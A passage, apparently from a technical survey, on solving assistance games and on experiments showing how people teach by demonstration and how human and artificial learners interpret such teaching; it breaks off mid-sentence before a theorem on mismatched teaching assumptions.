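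An invented version of the paperclip game illustrates this. Suppose $\theta$ can only be 0.1, 0.49 or 0.9, each with probability 1/3. There are $3^3 = 27$ rules. Under the expert's rule, a person at 0.1 or 0.49 makes two staples and a person at 0.9 makes two paperclips. After two staples, the coordinator's mean for $\theta$ is 0.295, so it has the observer make 90 staples, and the pair's average reward is 70.84. The best of the 27 rules differs only at 0.49, where the person makes one of each. Each act then reveals $\theta$, and the average reward rises to 72.20.

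For every pair of strategies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same total reward, so finding its best policy also finds the parties' best pair of strategies. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker cannot see the whole state and must act on a belief about the hidden part. Researchers already had many algorithms for solving POMDPs.

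The coordinator needs to track only the current state and the observer's belief about $\theta$, because nothing else about the past affects later rewards. At least one best pair of strategies therefore depends only on that state and belief, plus $\theta$ in the person's case. In other decentralised problems, each party may keep collecting private observations, and a coordinator would have to track everything each might have seen. In an assistance game, the number of hidden possibilities stays at $|S| \times |\Theta|$ however long the game lasts.

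However, the coordinator has to choose among whole rules, and there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ of them. With three acts and ten values of $\theta$, there are 59,049 rules, and with a hundred values there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The coordinator also has to consider each rule together with each of the observer's acts.

### Letting the person choose for herself

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dhruv Malik and colleagues, removed the rules from the search. It started from value iteration, which plans backwards from the last step and builds conditional plans for the observer, such as "prepare meat now; if she prepares bread, prepare more bread; if she prepares tomatoes, prepare more tomatoes". For each plan $\rho$, the computer stores the value $V_\rho(s,\theta)$ for every state $s$ and every $\theta$. An observer with belief $b$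 picks the plan with the highest average value, $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,V_\rho(s,\theta)$.

A Bellman update is the step that calculates a plan's value from the values of its continuations. Malik and colleagues noticed that the person's problem becomes easy once the observer's plan is fixed. She knows $\theta$, and the plan specifies how the observer will respond to each of her acts, so the value of an act to her is

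$$Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\rho) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; V_{\rho(a^H)}(s',\theta),$$

where $a^R$ is the observer's present act under the plan and $\rho(a^H)$ is the plan it follows after seeing $a^H$. The revised update takes her best act and ignores the others:

$$V_\rho(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\rho).$$

This loses nothing, because once the observer's plan is fixed, what a rule prescribes at $\theta = 0.1$ has no effect on the reward at $\theta = 0.9$. The computer can therefore find the best rule one value of $\theta$ at a time. Suppose the observer plans to make a large batch of whatever the person made. At $\theta = 0.49$, the person's total reward is 45.08 if she makes two paperclips, 51 if she makes one of each and 46.92 if she makes two staples, so she makes one of each. With three values of $\theta$, three such comparisons replace a search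 through 27 rules, and with a hundred values, a hundred comparisons replace a search through $5 \times 10^{47}$. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that each step of value iteration needs less time and memory by a factor of about $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

The same change makes room for people who make mistakes. Instead of the maximum, the computer can take an average over her acts, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one:

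$$V_\rho(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H\big)\, Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\rho).$$

The only requirement is that her probabilities $\pi_H$ depend on $Q_H$, so that she takes the observer's later responses into account. A noisily rational person meets this requirement, but the solution is then not strictly an equilibrium, because she doesn't always choose her best response. It is still the observer's best plan for a person who errs in this particular way.

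Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a cooking game in which each party adds one ingredient or waits at every step. With two ingredients, the times in seconds were:

| Possible recipes | Search over rules | Revised update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 |

Extra ingredients increase computation more than extra recipes do, because they give both parties more acts and the observer many more conditional plans. With three ingredients, the search over rules had not finished after two hours, while the revised update took five seconds. For larger games, the researchers built the update into approximate methods that sample possible futures, and they solved one game with about $10^{10}$ states. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted sampler still averaged only 0.63 out of a possible 1 after 30,000 samples,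 compared with 0.43 and 0.51 for the two standard samplers.

In the joint solutions, the person acts to teach the observer what she wants. In one game she wants either a sandwich, which takes one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. An expert who wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with meat or bread. Seeing bread therefore lowers the observer's probability of soup only from 0.5 to 0.4. In the joint solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the observer can then rule out soup because she would have added tomatoes if she wanted it.

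### A recursion over beliefs

A year earlier, Fisac and colleagues had taken a different route to a noisily rational person. They treated the value of an act as a function of the observer's current belief $b$ and wrote down four relations that have to hold together. Their person sees the observer's act $a_R$ before she chooses her own act $a_H$. If $Q_\theta(a_H,a_R)$ is the value of the two acts in the present state and at the belief $b$, the relations are

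$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_\theta(a_H \mid a_R) &\propto e^{\beta Q_\theta(a_H,a_R)}\\
b'(\theta) &\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_\theta(a_H \mid a_R)\\
a_R^{*} &= \arg\max_{a_R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{a_H} \pi_\theta(a_H \mid a_R)\, Q_\theta(a_H,a_R)\\
Q_\theta(a_H,a_R) &= r_\theta(a_H,a_R) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q'_\theta(a'_H,a'_R)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line gives the person's choice probabilities, the second gives the observer's new belief after the choice, and the third gives the observer's best act. The fourth adds the present reward to the value of what follows, where $Q'_\theta$ is the value at the next step, when the observer's belief is $b'$. The relations are circular, because $Q_\theta$ depends on $b'$, which depends on the person's choice probabilities, which depend on $Q_\theta$. The computer works backwards from the last step, and at each step it has to find a fixed point,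 which is a set of values that satisfies all four relations at once.

In a simple invented example, a person wants either soup or salad, and the observer assigns these probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The person can wait or add spinach, which makes soup impossible. If she waits, the observer makes whichever dish it then considers more likely. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

For $\beta = 5$, we start by guessing that waiting will convince the observer that the person wants soup. Under this guess, a person who wants soup gets 1 by waiting and 0 by adding spinach, so she waits with probability 0.993. A person who wants salad gets 0 by waiting and 1 by adding spinach, so she waits with probability 0.007. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants soup given that she waited is 0.97, which confirms the guess. The same guess fails at $\beta = 1$. A person who wants soup then waits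 with probability 0.73 and one who wants salad with probability 0.27, so waiting raises the observer's belief in soup only to 0.40, and the observer still makes salad.

The opposite guess, that the observer will make salad even if she waits, is also self-confirming. Her actions then can't change the dish, so she chooses at random regardless of what she wants, and the observer learns nothing from her waiting. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed point may not be unique. This is another form of the problem of competing conventions.

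Their test task, ChefWorld, has three ingredients that the parties prepare in stages. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person cannot finish a dish that needs either without its help. With four recipes, all equally likely at first, the simulated pairs prepared the right one in the following percentages of games:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
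|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts as an expert, observer expects one | 24 | 38 | 46 | 71 |
| Person teaches, observer expects it | 29 | 70 | 97 | 100 |

An observer that picked a recipe at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, so teaching achieves little at $\beta = 1$. The large gain at $\beta = 2.5$ is consistent with the result from the small kitchen, where waiting becomes a usable signal only when $\beta$ exceeds about 1.4. Both the person and the observer change in each row of the table, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the person teaching from the benefit of the observer expecting it. The simulated people also chose exactly as the observer's model assumed.

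Malik and colleagues avoid the fixed point because their plans prescribe a response to each act rather than to each belief, so the computer can calculate the person's choices without first working out what the observer will believe. They also point out that the earlier method, which divides the range of beliefs into a grid, does not guarantee an optimal answer and scales less well than theirs. With either method, the problem is still hard in general because POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which means computer scientists know of no algorithm that solves all of them in a reasonable time and doubt that one exists.

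### Four models and one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a program can skip nearly all of this work by taking two shortcuts. The first is to plan as if the observer will know $\theta$ from the next step on. The program then needs only $Q^O(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, the value of a pair of current actions if both parties know $\theta$ afterwards, which it can calculate by ordinary planning without hidden information. The second is to replace the search for a fixed point with four models: a lone expert, a literal observer who expects that expert, a person who teaches that observer, and a pragmatic observer who expects the teaching.

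The example is a building task with blocks. The person wants one of two four-block shapes, low or tall, and does not care where it stands or which way it faces. The observer learns nothing from her first block, because both shapes need it. The observer then puts a second block on top, which also fits both shapes. The person and the observer each have one block left, which can go at the side or on top. The low shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

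| Person's block | Observer's block | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The lone expert places her block as if she had to finish the shape by herself. If she wants the low shape, she always places it at the side. If she wants the tall one, both positions are equally good, and she uses each half the time.

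The literal observer expects this behaviour. Let $b$ be its prior probability that she wants the low shape. After it sees a block at the side, its belief is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The grass example has the same structure, with the pavement in place of the side block. If $b$ is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33. The observer still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the observer is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

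This happens whenever $b$ is below 1/3, because $2b/(1+b)$ is then below one half. Modeling the person as more rational doesn't help, since the formula already describes a perfect expert. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call $2b/(1+b)$ an inference ceiling and call the observer incorrigible because the person cannot steer it to her goal. More generally, suppose $k$ acts are best for her true goal, and all of them are also among the $m$ acts that are best for the only alternative. The ceiling is then $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. If $k = m$, the observer learns nothing from the act.

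The model of the teaching person assumes that the literal observer is itself noisily rational, and this matters a great deal. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$ for the observer, it answers a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. Her average rewards are:

| | She places it at the side | She places it on top |
|---|---|---|
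| **She wants the low shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **She wants the tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She should therefore place her block at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. For an expert acting alone, the two positions were equally good for the tall shape, but the top is now better because the observer is less likely to make a mistake after seeing a block there.

The pragmatic observer expects the teaching person to choose the better act in each row. It therefore becomes certain that she wants the low shape if she puts a block at the side, and the tall shape if she puts one on top. It completes the right shape every time, as long as its prior gave both shapes some probability.

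Without the noise, the argument would fail when $b$ is below 1/3. A perfectly reliable literal observer would build the tall shape after either act, so the person would have no reason to prefer one to the other. With a nearly reliable observer, she has only a slight reason. At $b = 0.2$ and an observer $\beta$ of 10, the better act raises her average reward by only about 0.0025. To choose it ten times as often as the other, she would need her own $\beta$ to be about 900, compared with about 5 when the observer's is 1. An observer with $\beta$ close to zero responds almost at random, so a person who wants the tall shape also gains little by choosing the right signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive both patterns and set the observer's $\beta$ to 1 in their simulations.

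The example is also an easier test than it looks, because the pragmatic observer puts its block at the side in both cases. An observer that ignored the person and always put its block there would let her choose the shape just as well. The literal observer fails because it acts on a confident guess and overrides her choice. The example therefore supports the warning about overconfident inference more than the claim that the observer needs to read her signal.

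### When one round is enough

The general result needs two conditions. First, no act may be a best choice for the teaching person under two different goals. Second, after any of her best acts, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the observer had known her goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game that meets both conditions action-separable. They prove that in such a game the teaching person and the pragmatic observer, both perfectly rational, form an equilibrium that is also the best pair of strategies for the whole game.

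No pair can earn more than two parties would if both knew $\theta$. In an action-separable game, one act reveals the goal without any loss, so the pair earns this maximum under every goal. Since no other pair can do better, it is an equilibrium.

The three-value paperclip game meets the first condition but not the second. Each of the three people makes a different pair of items, but the person at $\theta = 0.49$ gives up 0.02 to teach. The original game, with a continuous $\theta$, meets neither condition, yet one round of best responses reaches its best pair of policies, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

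The program checks both conditions before using the result. For each act, it calculates the literal observer's belief and noisy response. For each goal, it finds the person's best acts, and it stops if two goals share a best act or if an act reduces reward. The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A^H| \times |A^R|$, so doubling the number of goals doubles it. The program also needs the values $Q^O$, but computing them requires planning with a known goal, which is much easier than planning over beliefs.

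Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when an act fits several goals. Such an act reveals only part of the answer, so teaching would take several steps. They tested the method on the two shapes in simulation, not with people. They also argue that pragmatic observers give people more control even when the model of the person is wrong, but other researchers dispute this.

### Training against a fixed model of the person

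One act can separate at most as many goals as there are possible acts, because each goal needs its own act. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study a game far beyond this limit. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the observer helps, but only she can see the house in advance. The parties have more than 20,000 possible acts, but there are over $10^{400}$ possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

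The researchers fix a model of the person and train the observer to be a best response to it, instead of looking for a joint solution. This leaves a single-agent POMDP, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed to solve. Early in training, most blocks the observer placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from the choice of act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and AssistanceZero uses both predictions to search for the observer's best act. The block predictions serve as the observer's belief about $\theta$, because a list of all possible houses would be too long to store.

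The result depends on the model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build houses alone, and one of these approximates a noisily rational person. Three copied the recorded behaviour of five people, who had built alone in half of the 18 sessions and with a human helper in the rest. The last three combined this copying with planning. The table shows four of the eight, with prediction error measured on people building alone:

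| Model of the person | Error in predicting real people's acts | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational builder | 12.23 | 99% |
| Optimising builder | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copied from all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copied from all sessions, with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The builders trained only on reward were much too fast and predicted people's behavior poorly. Observers trained with them performed worst. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model in the fourth row. In simulation, the observer trained with it built 26 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179.

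None of the eight models chooses its actions to teach the observer. The reward-trained builders learned to work alone, and the planning models plan as if the observer will do nothing. Models that copy people could still have learned some teaching behavior from them, because in half the recorded sessions people worked with a helper who could not see the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues also define the person's strategy as depending only on the state and $\theta$. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that this loses nothing, but in that result the strategy also depends on the observer's belief. A person who cannot take that belief into account can't tell when she has taught enough.

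Sixteen people then tried the trained observer. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and once in each of four conditions, in random order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human player and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human helper. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. A literal observer could do this too, because people have reason to break a wrong block whether or not anyone is watching. The study shows that an observer can be useful at this scale without a model of teaching, but it did not test whether such a model would make the observer more useful.

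### Learning to cooperate by playing

All the methods so far calculate a solution before the parties meet. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead have the parties start without a shared convention and learn a solution over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees a new $\theta_t$ and acts, the observer sees her action and replies, and both receive a reward. The observer never sees $\theta_t$, so it cannot tell what another reply would have earned.

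The researchers measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total with a fraction $c$ of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = c\,\max_{\sigma,\rho}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\sigma,\rho;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\sigma_t,\rho_t;\theta_t).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the person's strategy and $\rho$ is the observer's. The guarantees hold for $c = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent. Regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the parties agree beforehand on a code that lets the person send the observer a new strategy to follow, the rate improves to $T^{1/2}$. Making the bound on average regret ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and about 100 times as many with it.

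The fraction of 63 per cent comes from a limit on computation. Suppose a person has three buttons and an observer can cook a hundred dishes, each of which suits some of her moods. With three buttons she can get at most three different dishes, so the two do best by choosing the three that together suit the most moods. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every assistance game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

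The same structure makes 63 per cent achievable, because each new dish adds less when the earlier ones already suit most moods, and efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. The person uses one of these methods to work out a good joint strategy from her past preferences, and she rarely changes strategy. The observer keeps a record for each of her acts, learns which reply brings the highest reward, and adapts when she changes strategy. The only information it needs about the game is its possible replies and the rewards it receives.

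The guarantee covers the worst case and can be weak in a particular game. In the paperclip game, 63 per cent of the best average is about 44, while an observer that ignores the person and always makes the mixed batch brings the total to about 51.5. The person also has to follow a demanding algorithm, so the method suits two programs better than a program and a human.

The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an opponent could choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds, the pair would keep losing a constant amount per round in some games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the faster rate is possible without a code agreed beforehand, as well as the case of a long interaction in which the person's preferences stay the same.

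## Whether people teach, and whether learners gain from it

In most of these joint solutions, the person changes what she does because an observer is learning from her. In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether real people do this. They ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In each experiment, one group did a task and the other showed a partner how to do it.

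### Choosing a revealing route

The first experiment used the grid with three possible goals. Every route eventually reveals its goal by ending there, but the showing model favours routes that rule out the other goals early.

Sixty people took part, and the researchers excluded one because of missing data. Everyone first had to find the reward without help. The researchers then told them where it was on each of eight trials. The doing group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The showing group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

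For two of the goals, the side from which people entered indicated whether they had taken the revealing route. The showing group took it an average of 1.82 times per goal and the doing group 1.05 times, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The paper gives both counts as out of three, but it lists three trials for one goal and only two for the other. The list is probably right, because the averages for the two goals, 1.73 and 1.15, then both come to about 58 per cent of trials. If so, the showing group took the revealing route on 73 per cent of trials and the doing group on 42 per cent. The showing group therefore took the less revealing route on more than a quarter of trials, even though they expected a bonus for informing a partner.

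The third goal was in the lower right corner, and the model predicted no difference between the groups there. But when the researchers looked at the paths, the showing group seemed to zigzag more. People in the showing group averaged 0.83 paths with more than one change of direction, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. The grid allows no diagonal moves, so a zigzag is the closest thing to a straight line. Ho and colleagues suggest that people zigzagged to signal that they were heading directly for the corner.

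This evidence is weaker than the main result, since the researchers noticed the pattern before they tested it (p = 0.03). If their explanation is right, though, people have ways of teaching that the model leaves out. An observer that expected people to teach exactly as the model does would probably miss the meaning of the zigzags.

### Teaching which colours are safe

In the second experiment, the partner needed to learn something that would apply on a different grid, whereas a partner in the first could have succeeded by copying the path. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points. Each of the other colors (orange, purple and cyan) was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for each step onto it, so there were eight possible reward functions.

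Sixty people took part again, and the researchers analysed data from 58 of them, 29 in each group. Everyone practised with all eight reward functions, first stepping on colours to learn which were safe and then using that knowledge on a new grid. In the main rounds, the researchers told both groups which colours were safe, and both groups earned 2 cents for each point they scored in the task. The researchers also told people in the showing group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a separate grid, and that the watcher's points would count towards the bonus of the person being watched.

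The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. The averages were:

| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
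| Returns to a place already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero if a person visits only one colour and rises as their visits spread more evenly across colours. The test statistic printed for returns is about half the value calculated from the averages and their standard errors, but the difference is significant with either value.

The two groups earned about the same total reward, which is unsurprising because neither safe tiles nor extra steps reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that people will make some extra effort to inform a partner, but not that they will give up reward to do so, as the person in the paperclip game does.

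Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the reward weights that would make a noisily rational person most likely to take those paths. The algorithm recovered the true weights more accurately from the showing group's paths, even though it interprets every path literally. Someone who stays on orange tiles when a white one is beside her provides evidence that orange is safe, whatever her reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same advantage in their grid simulation, but their simulated teacher was programmed for the specific algorithm it was teaching, whereas the people in this experiment thought they were teaching another person.

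### Taking risks to inform

In a later experiment, teaching could lose people points. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, asked 80 people to cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four and weak ones one time in four, and all the jumpers in a round were the same kind. Every player knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also had to convey the kind to a partner, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

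A player who tries to jump over a red tile from a strong jumper lands on the tile one time in four, so she loses 2.5 points on average. From a weak jumper, she loses 7.5. An observer that only records whether jumps succeed learns as much from a jump over a safe tile, but an observer that considers her intentions learns more from the risky jump, because she would be less likely to try it if she knew the jumpers were weak. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher for each kind of observer. Both teachers jumped more often than somebody who was only doing the task, but only the teacher who expected the observer to consider intentions made risky jumps more often.

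People behaved like that second teacher. The showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. A right answer from the partner is worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so an attempt that loses 2.5 points is worth making if it raises the partner's chance of being right by more than 2.5 percentage points. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the paperclip game, because people accepted a likely loss on the task to influence what their partner would conclude.

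In all three experiments, however, the researchers asked one group to teach and told its members they would benefit if their partner did well. They gave the other group no reason to think about a learner. The results are good evidence that people can teach and will do so when they are asked and have something to gain. They don't show how often people teach without being asked, which matters for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' prediction that experienced users will start to give instructive demonstrations.

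### Knowing that one is being taught

A pragmatic observer should learn more than a literal one from a person who is teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested this by showing the 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment to new people. Each observer watched one path, judged whether each of the three colours was safe, and gained or lost 5 cents per answer. The researchers told half the observers that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Two people saw each path in each condition, for a total of about 1,850 observers.

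The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from the showing group. They were 1.14 times as high when observers knew someone was trying to teach them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. These factors are ratios of odds, although the paper describes them as increases in accuracy. If an observer would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, the first factor would raise this to about 86 per cent and the second to about 82.

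Observers also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Watching somebody who was teaching raised it by 3.3 points and the instruction raised it by 3.6, although the instruction improved the answers much less than teaching did. The instruction's effect did not differ significantly between paths from people who were teaching and paths from people who were not. *Communication in Action* reports these results again from the same data, so it is not an independent replication.

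In a new test with the jumper tiles, Ho and colleagues had 320 people watch the recorded rounds and decide whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a right answer were more than twice as high when the player had been showing, but it made no difference whether observers knew this. The researchers suggest that little was left to infer because the observers had only two possibilities to tell apart instead of eight. Their simulations had also predicted little difference between literal and pragmatic observers in this test.

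In both tasks, people learned more from a teacher, but knowing they were being taught helped only slightly or not at all. Literal interpretation already worked well in these tasks. Pragmatic interpretation may matter more when an act makes little sense unless the person is teaching, and Ho and colleagues discuss several experiments with children that fit this idea.

In one of them, by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman, an experimenter was tidying up when a wooden block landed on some paperclips, which stuck to it. With some children, the experimenter seemed to drop the block and said "Oops!" With others, he placed it there on purpose, either without addressing the child or after saying "Look, watch this." The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips with the blocks.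 Placing the block deliberately without addressing the child had no more effect than dropping it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

These children may simply have paid more attention when the experimenter spoke to them. A study of infants by Ildikó Király and colleagues is harder to explain that way. An experimenter switched on a light by touching it with her head, while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. When she first looked at the infant and called its name, infants copied the head movement more often if her hands had been free. Without this contact, the researchers found no such difference. Greater attention alone should have increased copying whether or not her hands were free. A pragmatic observer can reason that a teacher with free hands would have used them unless using her head mattered.

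Ho and colleagues show that their model reproduces the main patterns in these studies. They built these versions after the results were known, so the agreement supports pragmatic interpretation as an explanation but is not an independent test of it.

A recent study with adults again found a large effect on the side of the person who informs and a small one on the side of the person who interprets. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, had 60 people place identical-looking keys on trays to help somebody else guess which door each key opened. Another 50 people interpreted the placements. A model that weighed information against walking distance had a correlation of 0.95 with where people put the keys, compared with 0.32 for a model that considered distance alone. For the people who interpreted the placements, the corresponding figures were 0.95 and 0.91.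 (The researchers chose the settings of all four models to fit these data.)

The small difference for interpreters comes partly from layouts where distance doesn't show which door the key opens. In one layout, the key is on a middle tray, equally far from both doors. People tend to think the key opens the second door, because a helpful designer would have put a key to the first door on one of the trays to the left. They are reasoning from what the designer did not do, just as a pragmatic observer does when a person stays off the grass.

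### Programs that teach programs

Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, used programs as both teacher and learner. They began with a game in which a player draws two coloured balls. Drawing two orange balls, or pink then orange, achieves goal 1. Drawing orange then pink achieves goals 1 and 2 together. An ordinary teacher demonstrating goal 1 can use any of these draws.

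The researchers gave another teacher an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its draws. It learned to avoid drawing orange followed by pink, which fits both goals. It also avoided drawing two orange balls, because the first ball does not yet reveal the goal. That left pink followed by orange, and its learners consistently learned faster.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, applied the method to simulated robot arms that arrange three blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose a red and a green block are close together, a blue one is farther away, and the goal is to put blue next to green. Moving the blue block over also puts it next to red, so the learner can't tell which was intended. A teaching robot moves the green block to the blue one instead. In situations chosen for their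 ambiguity, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations left the goal unclear 64 per cent of the time, and the teaching robot's did so 9 per cent of the time.

The learner had to infer each demonstration's goal. It applied Bayes' rule, using its own policy to model how somebody with each goal would act. The teacher told it whether the inferred goal was right, and the learner trained on the demonstration only if it was. It also practised by itself. Learners that the paper calls pragmatic received an extra reward when they could infer their own goals from their own movements.

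The researchers measured how often the learner inferred the right goal and how often it could reach a goal it was given, and multiplied the two. A learner that did each half the time would score 0.25. The product equals the chance of doing both only if the two are independent. The results were:

| Teacher and learner | Right goal inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal reached, 100 demonstrations | Score, 100 demonstrations | Score, 1,000 demonstrations |
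|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Teaching robot, literal learner | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Teaching robot, "pragmatic" learner | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Teaching doubled the literal learner's score when demonstrations were scarce, but added much less when they were plentiful. An ordinary teacher and a literal learner needed 500 demonstrations per goal to reach a score of 0.62, which the best pair reached with 100.

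The change to the learner helped even more than the change to the teacher, but this doesn't show that recognising teaching helps. The "pragmatic" learner has no model of the teacher, so it is not a pragmatic observer in the usual sense. It learns to act in ways that reveal its own goals, which also makes its policy better for inferring the goals of others, and this is why it gained so much even from an ordinary teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither program models the other and leave such modelling to future work.

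### Whether teaching is too hard for people

Osa and colleagues raise a practical objection to assistance games. A person may find it easier to do a task almost optimally than to teach it to a robot optimally, because optimal teaching also requires her to consider how the robot learns.

People probably cannot teach optimally, since even a computer struggles to find the exact solution in large problems. But the expert assumption fails as soon as people noticeably adjust their behaviour to teach, and the participants in these experiments did so after brief instructions. In the coloured-tile experiment, they received no feedback while teaching. Their teaching was imperfect, but both people and a standard algorithm learned more from it than from ordinary performance.

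In each of Ho and colleagues' experiments, the participants had first been learners themselves, and had to discover where the reward was, which colours were safe or how strong the jumpers were. This gave them an advantage that the owner of a new robot may lack, because when they taught, they could ask what they would have concluded from the same moves. The artificial teachers similarly checked whether they could infer their own goals. This shortcut requires no detailed model of the learner, but it works only if the learner draws much the same conclusions as the teacher.

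A robot may draw different inferences from a demonstration than a person would, for instance because its sensors detect different things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) studied a related problem using a cooperative game in which the teacher and the learner did not always see the same things. The mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey fine detail. This suggests that demonstrations can still work when the teacher is somewhat wrong about the learner. But in the experiments by Ho and colleagues and by Ying and colleagues, people were informing other people, so the results cannot establish that anyone would teach a robot or a language model equally well.

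Teaching also takes effort. In the paperclip game, it raises the average reward by only about 0.4 per cent, which would hardly justify much thought. Somebody who finds teaching too difficult can just do the task and let the observer infer what it can. Some people will therefore probably teach and others won't, and the same person will probably teach on some occasions and not on others, so the difficulty of teaching does not restore the expert assumption.

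## What happens when the observer is wrong about whether the person is teaching

An observer usually can't tell in advance whether a person will teach or just do the task, so it can make two mistakes. If the observer is literal and the person is teaching, it learns too little from what she avoids. If the observer is pragmatic and the person is literal, it treats a choice she made for no particular reason as a message. Milli and Dragan proved that the same one of these mistakes is worse in every common-payoff game.

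### Ranking the four pairings

Let $\sigma_0$ be the literal person's strategy and $\rho_0$ the literal observer's, which is the best response to $\sigma_0$. The teaching person's strategy $\sigma_1$ is her reply to $\rho_0$, and the pragmatic observer's strategy $\rho_1$ is the best response to $\sigma_1$. With $V(\sigma,\rho)$ as the payoff that both parties expect, the theorem is

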